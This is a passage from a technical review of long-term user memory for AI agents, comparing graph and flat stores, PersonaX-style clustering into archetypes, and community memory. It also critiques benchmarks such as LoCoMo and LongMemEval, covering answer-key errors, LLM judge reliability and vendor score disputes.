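A later version, *PersonalAI 2.0* (Menschikov, Iskornev and colleagues, 2026), keeps the same search algorithms but has a model plan the search steps and revise the plan as results come in. Letting the model revise its plan raised scores by an average of 18 points across five test sets. PersonalAI 2.0 beat earlier methods by an average of nine points on two sets of multi-hop questions, but its scores on TriviaQA and HotpotQA did not differ significantly from HippoRAG 2's. The results show that planning helps with multi-step questions, but they reveal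 little about habits because all five sets test public knowledge.

### Mem0 with and without a graph

Chhikara and colleagues tested the flat and graph versions of Mem0 on the same personal conversations, those of LoCoMo. The graph version searches in two ways. It finds the names in the question and collects the edges around them, and it also compares the embedding of the whole question with that of every triple. The scores are the percentage of answers that an LLM judge accepted:

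| Type of question | Flat facts | With graph |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hop (the answer is in one message) | 67.1 | 65.7 |
| Multi-hop | 51.2 | 47.2 |
| Open-domain (needs outside knowledge too) | 72.9 | 75.7 |
| Temporal | 55.5 | 58.1 |
| All | 66.9 | 68.4 |

Adding the graph raised the overall score by about a point and a half. It helped with questions about time, which suggests it may help with routines. But it lowered the score on multi-hop questions by four points, even though following edges should help most there. Chhikara and colleagues suggest that the graph may have added redundant information. The graph doubled the store to about 14,000 tokens per conversation and tripled the median search time to about half a second. It also put twice as much text into each prompt, so some of the gain may have come from the extra text rather than the relations.

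Mem0 has since removed graph memory from its open-source software. According to codepointer's *Agent Memory Systems and Knowledge Graphs*, a simpler feature that links memories mentioning the same names replaced it in April 2026. Mem0's paid platform still builds a graph automatically, but according to the company's guide, the connections now help determine each search result's score. The platform no longer returns the relations as a separate list.

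### Finding the right conversation without following edges

Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Does Memory Need Graphs?*, compared several graphs with a flat index, using the same models for each. For each question in LongMemEval, they measured how much of the relevant history appeared among the top five sessions. The flat index, which used summaries, facts and keywords, found 90.5% on the shorter version of the test and 70.6% on the longer.

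A graph that linked similar memories did worse, scoring 84.2% and 60.4%, because its edges brought in too much irrelevant material. A graph of plain triples scored 91.2% and 66.1%. Adding a written description to each person or thing in the graph gave the best results, 93.3% and 76.6%. These descriptions could hold events that don't fit into a triple.

Following the graph's edges helped very little. When Hu and colleagues added the immediate neighbours of each matching node, the share found in the top five stayed at 96.4%. They therefore left this step out of their final comparison and used the graph as an index of people and things with descriptions.

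The graph worked well as an index for finding the original text. When GPT-4o received the full sessions that each method found, it answered 89.2% of the shorter test's questions correctly with the graph and 76.0% with the flat index. When it received only the stored descriptions, it scored 69.0% with the graph and 75.2% with the flat index. Hu and colleagues explain that each flat entry covered a whole session and so held more information than a graph description of one person or thing. An agent would probably do better using the graph to find past conversations than relying on the graph's descriptions of them.

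The model that builds the graph also made a difference. On HaluMem, a test with many changing facts, a graph built by Llama 3.1 8B led to 49.4% correct answers, compared with 58.6% for the flat index. When GPT-4o-mini built the graph and GPT-4o answered, the graph scored 63.2% and the flat index 56.5%.

### What researchers have yet to show about user graphs

*Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026) reviews this field. In the systems it covers, a graph can connect details about a user across sessions, distinguish current information from old, and link a general claim to the events behind it. Links to events don't guarantee that anyone will correct a mistake.

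It is much less certain that this structure makes an assistant better. The survey concludes, citing experiments by Hu and colleagues, that graphs do not automatically improve retrieval. It also finds no single best way to build and maintain them. Most benchmarks check only the final answer, so a system can pass with a faulty graph. Two of the twelve benchmarks that the survey compares explicitly test how well a system organises its memory.

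Habits get little attention in this work. The survey groups them with past events and illustrates the category with a single missed flight. It sorts researchers' measures into five groups: answers, retrieval, the user's profile, changes to memory, and cost. None of the measures it lists checks whether a stored frequency matches how often the user did something.

Conflicting information is another difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish a change in the user's situation, a correction of an earlier mistake, and two statements that are each true in different circumstances. For example, a worker may want help in the code editor but not in the browser, and a system that always keeps the newest statement would delete one of the two. Some graphs, such as Zep's, date their edges to show when a fact was valid, but dates alone don't separate habits that hold at the same time in different applications.

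The survey also lists deletion as an open problem. If the worker asks the agent to forget one of the two translations, a program can update a frequency graph by recounting. Translation's share of browser requests then falls from 2/6 to 1/5. In a fact graph, a model may already have used that event to write a broader statement, such as "works with foreign clients". Deleting the event removes the evidence for the statement, but the statement can stay in the graph and keep influencing the agent.

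## How does clustering turn behaviour into archetypes?

Clustering produces a memory that a person can read in a few minutes. Software sorts the event log into clusters of similar events, and a language model writes a short description, or archetype, of each cluster. The invented worker might have one archetype about debugging invoice scripts with an assistant's help and another about translating documents in the browser. When the worker opens a program, the agent adds to its prompt the archetypes that best match the situation.

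The procedure comes from recommendation research. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2025) designed it in *PersonaX* for agents that predict which product a shopper will want next, and they call the descriptions personas. Tang and colleagues then applied it to their office logs, where it did worse than the frequency graph.

### From purchases to descriptions

PersonaX works in six steps:

1. Turn each past behaviour into an embedding. A behaviour here is a product, with a label for whether the user liked it.
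2. Group the embeddings into clusters.
3. Decide how many behaviours to take from each cluster.
4. Pick a sample from each cluster that is both typical and varied.
5. Have a language model write a description from each sample, and store it.
6. When the agent has to judge a new product, fetch the description that fits it best and add that to the prompt.

The clustering in step 2 is hierarchical. Each behaviour starts as its own cluster, and the program keeps merging the closest clusters until it reaches a distance threshold that developers set in advance. In PersonaX, any two behaviours in the same cluster must be less than this distance apart. The threshold determines the number of clusters, although Tang and colleagues also set a maximum.

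Shi and colleagues tried two ways of writing the descriptions. In the simpler one, the model summarises the sample. In the other, called reflection, the model is given two products, predicts which one the user preferred and rewrites the description if the prediction is wrong. Reflection needs many more model calls, so the team used it only for the shortest histories.

The first five steps run in advance, so the user waits only for the last. Shi and colleagues calculate that this cuts waiting time by 91% to 95% compared with writing a new profile for each request. Their estimate assumes three seconds per model call and ten uses of each stored description, and the saving would shrink if the descriptions needed more frequent updates.

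### Small clusters get a larger share

Step 3 protects minor interests. The program works up from the smallest cluster, each time dividing the remaining budget equally among the clusters not yet sampled. If a cluster has fewer behaviours than its share allows, the program samples all of them and leaves the rest of the share for larger clusters.

Suppose the program applies this rule to the worker's 23 requests for help, that the clusters match the five kinds of help, and that the budget is 14 events, or about 60%:

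| Kind of help | Requests in the log | Requests in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2 | 2 |
| Explanation | 3 | 3 |
| Lookup | 4 | 3 |
| Data analysis | 5 | 3 |
| Coding | 9 | 3 |

The sample keeps both translations, which a random sample might not. But coding help now looks as common as explanation, although the worker asks for it three times as often. This matters little when an agent is choosing books, because it mainly needs to know which kinds the user enjoys, whereas an agent deciding whether to interrupt someone needs to know how often each behaviour occurs.

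### Choosing typical and varied events

If the program took only the events nearest the centre of a cluster, they might all be nearly identical. If it took only the most unusual ones, the description might miss what the cluster has in common. PersonaX combines the two aims in a score, which Tang and colleagues print as:

J(S) = w_p × Σ 1/(1 + d(e, μ)) + w_d × (2/|S|) × Σ d(a, b)

S is the sample and |S| is the number of events in it. The first sum covers every event e in the sample, where d(e, μ) is the event's distance from the cluster centre μ. The second covers the distance between every pair of sampled events, a and b. The weights are w_p = α⁻¹⁰ for typicality and w_d = 1 − w_p for variety. Tang and colleagues use α = 1.06, which gives weights of about 0.56 and 0.44.

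This is the same score as in PersonaX. The notation in PersonaX is ambiguous about whether each pair counts once or twice, but the derivation in the appendix counts it once. Small changes in α have large effects because of the tenth power. Typicality has 99% of the weight when α is 1.001 and only 3% when α is 1.4. Shi and colleagues got their best results with α between 1.06 and 1.08.

Four events on a line are enough to show how the score works. Their positions are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and their centre is the average, 0.3. The program has to choose two of them.

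It uses a greedy method, which means that it adds one event at a time and never reconsiders. It begins with the event closest to the centre, at 0.2, which contributes 0.56 × 1/1.1, or 0.508. It then works out what each remaining event would add:

- The event at 0 would add 0.56 × 1/1.3 + 0.44 × 0.2 = 0.518.
- The event at 0.1 would add 0.56 × 1/1.2 + 0.44 × 0.1 = 0.509.
- The event at 0.9 would add 0.56 × 1/1.6 + 0.44 × 0.7 = 0.658.

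The results use the unrounded weights. The program takes 0.9, for a total score of 1.166. The best possible pair, 0 and 0.9, scores 1.176.

The greedy choice is arguably better for writing a description because it contains the most typical event and the most unusual one, while the highest-scoring pair consists of the two extremes.

Shi and colleagues also print a guarantee that the greedy method reaches at least 94.79% of the best possible score. Their formula for it is

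(1/κ_f) × (1 − exp(−κ_f × (1 − κ_g)))

where κ_f and κ_g measure how much the value of an event depends on which others are already in the sample. Their own values, κ_f = 0.9304 and κ_g = 0.9806, give about 2%, so the printed guarantee is wrong. This matters little in practice, because the samples are small enough to check exhaustively. Choosing four events out of 15, for example, allows only 1,365 combinations.

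### Results on music and books

Shi and colleagues tested PersonaX on Amazon reviews of CDs and books. They hid the last product each user had reviewed, mixed it with nine random ones and had the agent rank all ten. The table gives the percentage of tests in which the agent ranked the hidden product first. Random ranking would do so 10% of the time.

| Basis of the description | CDs, about 50 per user | CDs, about 200 per user | Books, about 480 per user |
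|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history, one description | 19 | 36 | 19 |
| Most recent products | 34 | 39 | 35 |
| Products most similar to the one being judged | 40 | 51 | 61 |
| Clusters, every product | 41 | 43 | 61 |
| Clusters, one product from each | 42 | 47 | 63 |
| Clusters, best sample size | 45 | 55 | 65 |

On books, most of the gain comes from splitting the history into clusters. A single description of the whole history scored 19%, while separate descriptions of each cluster scored 61% without any sampling. Choosing the sample carefully added only four more points. Even descriptions based on one product per cluster scored 63%, and a description of a single purchase is not very different from a retrieved event.

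PersonaX's lead over similarity search is smaller, at four or five points. It appears on all three datasets, which makes it more credible, but Shi and colleagues ran each experiment only once. They also report only whole-number percentages for this ranking task, even on the two datasets with 1,000 users, which suggests that each test covered about 100 people. If so, the margin of error on each score would be up to ±10 points.

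These tests measure taste. One description they produced is of a listener who prefers "rock and progressive music", likes live recordings and dislikes generic pop albums. That is enough to pick the right CD out of ten, even though the description includes no counts or dates. The tests are weaker evidence that an agent can use archetypes to predict when a worker will want help.

### How far apart can two events in a cluster be?

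The four events in the worked example form one cluster only if the threshold is above 0.9:

| Threshold | Clusters |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0; 0.1; 0.2; 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0, 0.1 and 0.2; 0.9 |
| 1.4 | 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 |

At the lowest threshold, the model would describe each of the four events separately, so the memory would only restate the log. At the highest, the unusual event is lost in a general description. For the office worker, a threshold that is too low might separate work on invoice_parser.py from work on invoice_printer.py, while one that is too high might merge the two translations with the browser lookups.

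Shi and colleagues found little difference between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. On books, PersonaX's mean reciprocal rank was 73.2 with the best settings and 71.6 with the worst in their recommended range. This measure is the average of one divided by the position of the right answer, here multiplied by 100. Similarity search scored 71.9, so the worst settings removed PersonaX's advantage.

Tang and colleagues adopted a threshold of 0.7 for their office logs, but a threshold that suits book purchases may not suit other data. In *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran a version of PersonaX on search and shopping logs. They found that low thresholds produced mostly single-item clusters, so they chose 1.4.

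If every embedding has a length of 1, as is common, distance converts directly to cosine similarity:

cos = 1 − d²/2

A distance of 0.7 corresponds to a similarity of about 0.76, and 1.4 to 0.02. Under PersonaX's merging rule, a threshold of 1.4 would therefore allow almost unrelated texts into the same cluster. Other merging rules measure distance differently, so a threshold is hard to interpret without knowing the rule and the embedding model. A developer would have to check the clusters it produces for real users, and one value may not suit everyone.

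### Training a model to group and describe

Choi and colleagues avoid the threshold by having a language model do the grouping. They are mainly concerned with whether the descriptions are accurate, since a description can help predict a user's clicks and still be wrong about the user.

In this design, a model first summarises each day's log into short notes, called intent memories, about what the user was trying to do. A second model reads two to four weeks of these notes at once and writes several archetypes. Each archetype has a label, a few supporting statements and a list of the notes it is based on. On a log from a large Korean online service, this reduced an average of 291 actions per user to 84 notes and then to about five archetypes.

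To train the second model, Choi and colleagues had it write several sets of archetypes for each of 500 users and scored them on three main criteria:

- Cohesion measures whether the notes behind an archetype have similar embeddings and differ from the rest.
- Alignment is the share of those notes that support the archetype, according to an LLM judge.
- Truthfulness is the judge's view of whether the notes directly support the label and each statement.

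The score also penalises groups that are too small or too large, and sets of archetypes that leave out more than 30% of the notes. Training then made the model more likely to produce higher-scoring sets.

The trained model did better than the version of PersonaX that writes summaries on 300 test users from each of three logs. The prediction score in the table is the share of each user's archetypes that placed at least one of the user's actual choices from the following week in the top 100, averaged over users. The full lists contained about 4,600 to 44,000 items.

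| | Korean service | Shopping | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, PersonaX version | 0.707 | 0.635 | 0.599 |
| Truthfulness, trained model | 0.893 | 0.798 | 0.791 |
| Prediction, PersonaX version | 0.581 | 0.752 | 0.587 |
| Prediction, trained model | 0.737 | 0.769 | 0.678 |

Most of the improvement comes from the training. Before training, the same model scored 0.50 on prediction for the Korean service and 0.57 for shopping, both below the PersonaX version. A developer who asks a model without this training to group a user's history may therefore get worse results than one who clusters embeddings. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5, larger models that have since been replaced, also received lower truthfulness scores than the trained model when Choi and colleagues gave them the same instructions.

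The truthfulness scores come from an LLM judge. Choi and colleagues used a different judge for the final test than for training, which reduces the risk that the model had merely learned one judge's preferences. Still, unlike the other models, it was trained on the criteria used in the test. The improvement in prediction is more independent evidence, because the training used no future behaviour.

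Truthfulness and prediction were only loosely connected. When Choi and colleagues removed truthfulness from the training score, the archetypes' truthfulness fell from 0.893 to 0.840 on the Korean log, but prediction fell only from 0.737 to 0.726. A developer who checks only whether archetypes predict clicks could easily miss false statements about the user.

Some of the untrained model's archetypes misrepresented the user's habits. One described a person who "regularly searches for self-improvement information at consistent times of the day". The model had invented this routine from three notes about an English course, university admissions and university rankings, and the judge gave the archetype 0.2 for truthfulness. Another archetype described a planner of household storage, although six of its seven notes were about travel.

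Other descriptions were merely vague. Before training, the model labelled one user an "enthusiastic sports fan". After training, it used nearly the same notes to describe someone who mainly follows tennis and baseball. In another case, it replaced "practical homemaker" with a description of someone who often shops at Costco, and dropped two notes that didn't fit.

### What an archetype keeps and loses

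In Tang and colleagues' version, each archetype has 100 to 120 tokens and a user has at most 30, so the whole set takes up at most about 3,600 tokens, roughly a quarter of what one busy day of raw log would fill. The agent fetches the five archetypes closest to the current situation, which adds 500 to 600 tokens to the prompt. The worker could read the full set in one sitting and point out mistakes, which would be impractical with thousands of logged events.

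Choi and colleagues found that this compression can improve prediction. On the Korean log, the five or so archetypes predicted the following week better than the 84 notes they came from (0.74 against 0.66), but on the shopping log they did slightly worse (0.77 against 0.79).

The most serious loss is how often a habit occurs. Tang and colleagues cluster the events in which the user turned to an AI assistant separately from the others, so the worker's 12 editor events with a request and 8 without one end up in different clusters. The agent might fetch one archetype about asking for coding help and another about editing scripts without help, with nothing to show which is more common.

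The wording can also give a false impression of how often a behaviour occurs. Tang and colleagues prompt the model to turn specific actions into general habits, and give the example "User frequently consults API docs while coding". The model receives only a sample of one cluster, so it has little basis for "frequently". Adding counts to the description, such as "9 of 20 editor events", would fix much of this problem.

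Timing is easily lost too. For clustering, Tang and colleagues embed a summary of each event along with the application and window title, but again leave out the hour and weekday. The worker's two translations could produce an archetype about translating documents, but it would include Friday afternoon only if the summary mentioned it.

Clustering can overstate a rare habit or lose it. If the two translations form their own cluster, PersonaX's sampling rule keeps both, and the archetype may make them look like an established routine. If the limit of 15 clusters forces them into the same cluster as the lookups, the description may omit them. Choi and colleagues' penalty for small groups would also discourage a separate archetype for them. Exceptions to a habit may be sampled for variety, but a model that has to describe the general habit in 120 tokens will probably leave them out.

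Choi and colleagues' list of supporting notes lets people check an archetype against the history. PersonaX's published design doesn't link its descriptions to the history, so a user who disagrees with one can't see where it came from.

### User types and new users

Archetypes divide one person's behaviour into kinds. Developers can also cluster users into types, so that an agent can draw on what similar users do. User types are most attractive when a new user has almost no history.

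In *From Personal to Collective*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a memory shared by similar users, which they call community memory. Their system averages the embeddings of each user's past queries and responses into one list of numbers. It then sorts the users into a fixed number of communities with k-means, a method that assigns each user to the nearest centre, recalculates the centres and repeats. For each community, it trains a small set of extra model weights on the members' data. The memory is stored in these weights, so nobody can read it as they could an archetype.

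Averaging removes the distinctions that archetypes preserve. The earlier embedding example used two scores, one for code and one for figures. A user who spends half the time on pure programming, at (5, 0), and half on pure accounting, at (0, 5), has an average of (2.5, 2.5). A user who only writes scripts for spreadsheets has the same average, so the two would join the same community despite having no task in common.

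Wang and colleagues tested different numbers of communities on the 100 most active users in LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language models:

| Communities | News classification, accuracy | Film tagging, F1 | Product ratings, average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.842 | 0.644 | 0.196 |
| 5 | 0.854 | 0.668 | 0.186 |
| 10 | 0.852 | 0.689 | 0.193 |
| 20 | 0.849 | 0.673 | 0.248 |

F1 combines the share of predicted tags that are right with the share of right tags that the model finds. Five or ten communities worked slightly better than treating everyone as one group. With 20 communities, the error on product ratings was higher than with one group, perhaps because each community had too little data.

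The evidence on new users is less direct. Wang and colleagues found that shared memory raised news classification accuracy from 0.620 to 0.667 for the quarter of users with the shortest histories, but that memory covered the whole population. Community memory might help such users more if the system can place them in the right community from a handful of records.

The risk is that the agent treats a person as the average of their group. The adjusted rate used earlier for small counts shows how this happens and how it can fade. Suppose that people of the worker's type ask for help in 20% of code editor events, that this worker's true rate is 60%, and that the group's rate counts as ten events:

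| Worker's own editor events | Requests | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 1 | (1 + 2)/12 = 25% |
| 20 | 12 | (12 + 2)/30 = 47% |
| 200 | 120 | (120 + 2)/210 = 58% |

The group's rate is a reasonable starting point, but after 20 events it still pulls the estimate well below the worker's own rate. A system that never reduced the group's weight would keep underestimating that rate.

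Wang and colleagues recognise that personal and shared memory can conflict, as when someone likes niche films in a population that prefers mainstream ones. To balance the two, they add a set of weights for each user, trained on that user's own history. This correction is weakest for new users, who have little history to train the weights on and for whom the group has the most influence.

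## How is an agent's memory of a user tested?

Researchers test an agent's memory of a user by giving the agent a record of that user and scoring how it uses the record. The agent may have to answer questions about the past, choose a reply that suits the user, or predict what the user will want next. The best-known tests mostly check whether the agent can find facts. Tests of habits are newer and usually rely on invented users.

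### Scoring yes-or-no predictions

An agent that decides when to offer help can interrupt a user who wants none, or stay silent when the user wants some. Suppose an agent watches the invented worker's 60 events, 23 of which end in a request. It offers help 30 times, and 18 of those offers match a request. That leaves 12 unwanted offers, 5 missed requests and 25 correct silences. Researchers usually report four measures:

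- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. Here it is (18 + 25)/60, or 72%.
- Precision is the share of offers that the worker wanted, which is 18/30, or 60%.
- Recall is the share of requests that the agent caught, which is 18/23, or 78%.
- F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which gives 0.68.

According to Tang and colleagues, low precision leads to alert fatigue, in which people ignore or switch off an assistant that interrupts too often. They also note that when recall is low, people must stop work to ask for help.

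An agent can get a respectable F1 without any information about the user. On a balanced test, where the right answer is yes in half the cases, an agent that always says yes has an accuracy of 50%, a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1/1.5, or 0.667. An agent that gets 60% of the yes cases and 60% of the no cases right does better than chance, but its F1 is only 0.60.

These baselines depend on how often offering help is the right choice. In the worker's log it was right in 38% of cases, so always offering help gives 38% accuracy and an F1 of 0.55, while never offering it gives 62% accuracy and an F1 of zero. Both measures are hard to interpret without knowing that percentage.

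The agent must also offer the right kind of help. Tang and colleagues check whether the agent picked the right category, such as coding or translation, and measure how close the embedding of its predicted request is to that of the user's real one. Embedding similarity is the weaker measure, because "translate this into French" and "translate this into German" probably have similar embeddings, even though only one would help the user.

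### Scoring written answers

Questions about the past usually call for a short written answer. An older way to grade these answers is to count the words they share with a reference answer. Precision is then the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "7 May", the correct answer "She went on 7 May" gets an F1 of 0.57 and the wrong answer "8 May" gets 0.50. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locomo-Plus* that such scores partly measure a model's writing style.

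Most recent tests use an LLM judge instead. The judge reads the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, and usually marks the agent's answer correct or incorrect. The score is the share of answers marked correct.

### What the main tests ask for

LoCoMo and LongMemEval test whether an agent can answer questions about statements in long conversations. PersonaMem and its second version test whether its replies fit a particular user, and Locomo-Plus tests whether its advice respects something the user implied earlier. Two further tests start from records of behaviour. *LifeBench* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent with questions about a year of phone data, and *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has an agent operate a simulated phone.

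| Test | History | Size | Sample question or task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 16,000 to 26,000 tokens on average | 10 conversations, 1,986 questions | "How does Calvin stay motivated when faced with setbacks?" |
| LongMemEval-S | About 115,000 tokens, 40 to 60 sessions | 500 questions | "How many different doctors did I visit?" |
| PersonaMem | Up to 60 sessions | More than 180 histories | Pick the reply that fits the user's present tastes |
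| PersonaMem-v2 | Up to 128,000 tokens | 1,000 histories | The same, for tastes the user mostly never states |
| Locomo-Plus | A LoCoMo conversation with a hint added | LoCoMo's questions and a small new set | Should I start that new TV series? |
| LifeBench | One year, 3.66 million tokens | 10 users, 2,003 questions | What is the user's usual gym routine? |
| KnowU-Bench | A log of dated actions over several weeks | 4 users, 192 tasks | "Order lunch for me today" |

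**LoCoMo** tests how well an agent recalls facts. According to the paper that introduced it, *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, language models wrote the conversations from invented personas and timelines, and people then checked and edited them. Each conversation has about 600 turns over up to 32 sessions. The test includes 321 questions about dates or durations and 446 that an assistant should decline to answer.

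**LongMemEval** also tests facts, but some of its questions require combining evidence from several sessions. Chanhnourack (2026), in *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, follows the question about doctors through a memory system. The evidence is in 3 of the user's 45 sessions. A simple search that read ten sessions found none of the three, so the model answered that the user had recorded no visits. With a wider search, the model found all three doctors. It also had to avoid counting Dr Patel twice and ignore a colonoscopy that the user was only considering. This comes close to measuring a habit, but the number of doctors does not show how often the user sees one.

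**PersonaMem** tests whether an agent remembers a user's preferences, including ones that change. The agent usually chooses among several ready-made replies. For example, if a user who once loved team sports but has given them up asks for a weekend activity, a reply that suggests joining a football club would be out of date. The second version focuses on preferences that users reveal indirectly, so the agent has to infer them. Neither version is mainly about how often a user does something.

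**Locomo-Plus** tests agents with a hint and a later question that look unrelated. In Li and colleagues' example, a user says they are preparing for an important exam and want few distractions. Much later, they ask whether to start a popular television series. This tests memory of a single fact about the user's situation rather than a habit. A model writes a short dialogue containing the hint, people check that the hint is worth remembering, and the model then writes a question that depends on it. Software discards pairs with too many shared words or too similar embeddings, which removes the cases where semantic retrieval would work best. People check the remaining pairs, and those that pass are added to LoCoMo conversations. Any reply that respects the hint counts as correct.

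**LifeBench** tests habits directly in a group of 429 questions, out of 2,003, that also covers skills, emotions and preferences. Its users have about 14 events a day. Some leave traces in messages, calls, photos, notes, notifications and health records, while others leave none. The data also includes advertisements and other irrelevant material. MemOS, a memory system that combines several kinds of storage, answered the most questions correctly overall, but Hindsight, which keeps facts separate from inferences about the user, did better on the group that includes habits.

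**KnowU-Bench** tests whether an agent can act on a user's habits. It has 42 tasks with explicit instructions that need no memory, 86 that depend on the user's preferences, and 64 in which the agent receives no instruction. A model uses a profile of the user to write a log with entries such as "ordered an iced Americano", along with times and places. The agent sees the log but not the profile. A second model plays the user and answers the agent's questions from the profile.

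In the tasks without instructions, the agent must act, ask first or stay silent. Chen and colleagues run each situation with all four users: a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother. The right decision on the same morning may differ between users, so a general rule about mornings isn't enough. They separately score how often the agent acts when it should, stays silent when it should, and stops after the user refuses. One large open model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, stayed silent in 74% of the cases that called for silence but acted in only 32% of those that called for action, a difference that a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

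### Invented users and the timing of requests

None of these tests follows a real person over time. Cheng and colleagues explain that privacy, ethics and gaps in the data limit the use of real records. Invented users avoid these problems and come with known right answers, but their habits may be too tidy. KnowU-Bench's profiles store habits as rules, such as switching off the 7:30 alarm on Friday nights. The invented worker's 45% rate of coding requests is a looser pattern than these rules.

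LifeBench has a similar weakness. When the phone data lacked the evidence to answer a question, Cheng and colleagues generated more data to fill the gap, which nobody does for a real user. Human reviewers also checked a month of data for five of the users and judged at least 96% of entries reasonable. But that check covers only single entries, and a log of plausible events can still have an implausible rhythm.

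Tang and colleagues measured that rhythm with the burstiness score described earlier, B = (σ − μ)/(σ + μ), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gaps between requests. If every gap is four hours, σ is zero and B is −1. If the gaps are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours, the mean is still four hours but σ is six, so B is (6 − 4)/(6 + 4), or 0.2.

Tang and colleagues compared the volunteers' score of 0.787 with simulated behaviour. They kept the same candidate moments from the human records and had a language model decide at each one whether the user would turn to an assistant. The simulated requests scored 0.166, much closer to purely random timing. Since σ/μ = (1 + B)/(1 − B), the standard deviation was only 1.4 times the mean in the simulation, against more than eight times in the real data. Both versions drew on the same moments, so the long gaps that nights and weekends create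 in any log can't easily explain the difference.

This matters for learning habits in at least two ways. A memory that counts every request in a burst as independent evidence would look reliable on evenly spaced test data but become overconfident with a real user. A system tuned on such data could also treat a habit as ended after a quiet fortnight, when the worker has had no script to debug.

The comparison covers one way of simulating one kind of behaviour. LifeBench and KnowU-Bench built their logs differently, so the timing in those logs could be either more or less realistic. Developers could check by calculating the same score for them.

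### Errors in LoCoMo's answer key

*We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) found wrong reference answers for 99 of the 1,540 questions that researchers normally score, or 6.4%. One reference answer names a Ferrari 488 GTB, but the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and a caption describes a red sports car. Another gives a Sunday as the date for "last Saturday". For 24 questions, the reference answer attributes a statement to the wrong speaker. From a separate check, *LazyMem* (2026), a memory-system paper, reports a similar rate, with 19 faulty reference answers in 314 questions.

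A system that gave only true answers would therefore score about 93.6% if the judge followed the answer key exactly. A higher score would have to come from something other than better memory, such as a lenient judge or a system that happens to repeat the key's mistakes.

Tanguturi (2026) found in *ATANT v1.1* that 444 of the other 446 questions have no reference answer. A scoring program distributed with Mem0's code marks any answer as wrong when the reference is empty, so an agent that correctly declines to answer gets the same score as one that invents an answer. Most researchers leave these questions out.

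Grading answers against the conversation instead of the answer key can change a comparison. *MemStrata* (2026) did this for its own system and for Zep, a commercial graph-based memory system. With the same limit on retrieved text, MemStrata's score rose from 72.9% to 83.8%, while Zep's rose only from 59.3% to 62.5%. A blinded review of 30 Zep answers that had lost credit found the main point right in 27, but 25 added an unsupported detail, most often an exact date where the speaker had said only "last week". Grading such details more strictly is defensible, especially for habits that depend on dates, but MemStrata's developers chose the method and benefited from it.

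LongMemEval appears to have fewer errors. Chanhnourack found eight questionable references among the questions that one of his set-ups failed, and considers only one a clear mistake. He did not look for errors among the questions it passed.

### When judges and people disagree

Estimates of how often LLM judges agree with people vary widely. *EverMemOS* (2026) reports 98.4% agreement on LoCoMo, but from a sample of 25 answers. In *LazyMem*, three experts reviewed 3,768 LoCoMo verdicts, and agreement was 92.2%, compared with 97.4% on LongMemEval. In *A-TMA* (2026), the judge could also mark an answer as partly correct, and it agreed with a person on 72% of 50 LoCoMo answers. Many disagreements involved relative dates or missing qualifiers.

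Missing qualifiers are a particular concern for habits. "Translates documents on Fridays" differs from "has translated documents on two Fridays" in little besides the qualifier, and a judge that gives partial credit unreliably will probably also be unreliable at telling the two apart.

The auditors at penfieldlabs tested the judge by generating a deliberately wrong but on-topic answer to every scored LoCoMo question, and the judge accepted 62.8% of them. It caught about 89% of answers with a specific error, such as a wrong name, but accepted nearly two-thirds of the vague ones. The auditors conclude that score differences smaller than this can't be interpreted, which goes too far. Real systems don't give vague wrong answers to every question, and *LazyMem*'s much larger agreement figure comes from answers that real systems gave. The finding does show that a system which retrieves the right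 conversation but extracts nothing useful from it can have its vague wrong answers marked correct.

Rankings seem to vary less between judges than absolute scores do. In *Cooperative Memory Paging with Keyword Bookmarks for Long-Horizon LLM Conversations* (2026), four judges scored three methods on 100 questions. All four ranked the same method first, although Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently gave lower scores than DeepSeek-v3.2.

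### Different models behind the same memory

A score on these tests depends on the memory, the model that reads what it retrieves, the instructions to that model and the judge. *SmartSearch* (2026) found that published results differ in the judge, its instructions, the measure and the set of questions, so scores from two papers are often not comparable.

Chanhnourack gave the same retrieved text from LongMemEval to a range of answering set-ups, which got between 93 and 479 of the 500 questions right. Because the retrieved text was the same, the memory accounts for none of that range. The model alone doesn't account for all of it either, since some set-ups had extra tools or context. His best set-up scored 479 on one run and 475 on the next, and when the same judge graded the first run's answers again, it changed three verdicts. A lead of one or two questions over a competitor therefore isn't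 evidence that a system is better. Chanhnourack was testing his own product, Archivist, and used all 500 questions while developing it, so its ranking is less credible than his caution about that ranking.

Scores for small categories are noisier. LoCoMo has only 96 questions that call for outside knowledge or speculation, so a score of 70% on them has a margin of error of about nine points. Penfield calculates in *Proposal* that 56% of comparisons between systems within a single LoCoMo category are indistinguishable from chance.

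### Mem0, Zep and Letta

Companies that sell memory systems publish many of the best-known scores, and they have disputed each other's in public. The longest dispute concerns how well Zep does on LoCoMo:

| Source of the score | Zep's score |
|---|---|
| Zep's original claim | 84% |
| Mem0's paper (Chhikara and colleagues) | 66.0% |
| Mem0's recalculation | 58.4% |
| Zep's corrected claim | 75.1% |
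| Zep's more recent product page | 94.7% |

According to Atlan, another software vendor, Mem0 objected that Zep had wrongly counted the questions that an assistant should decline. A Mem0 co-founder, quoted by Tanguturi, replied in May 2025 that only the other four categories belong in the calculation.

Zep's *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* objects to Mem0's test set-up. It accuses Mem0 of labelling both speakers as the user, which would make one person seem to change identity with every message. It also says Mem0 put the dates into the text instead of the field designed for them, and ran searches one at a time. Zep corrected its own score in the same article.

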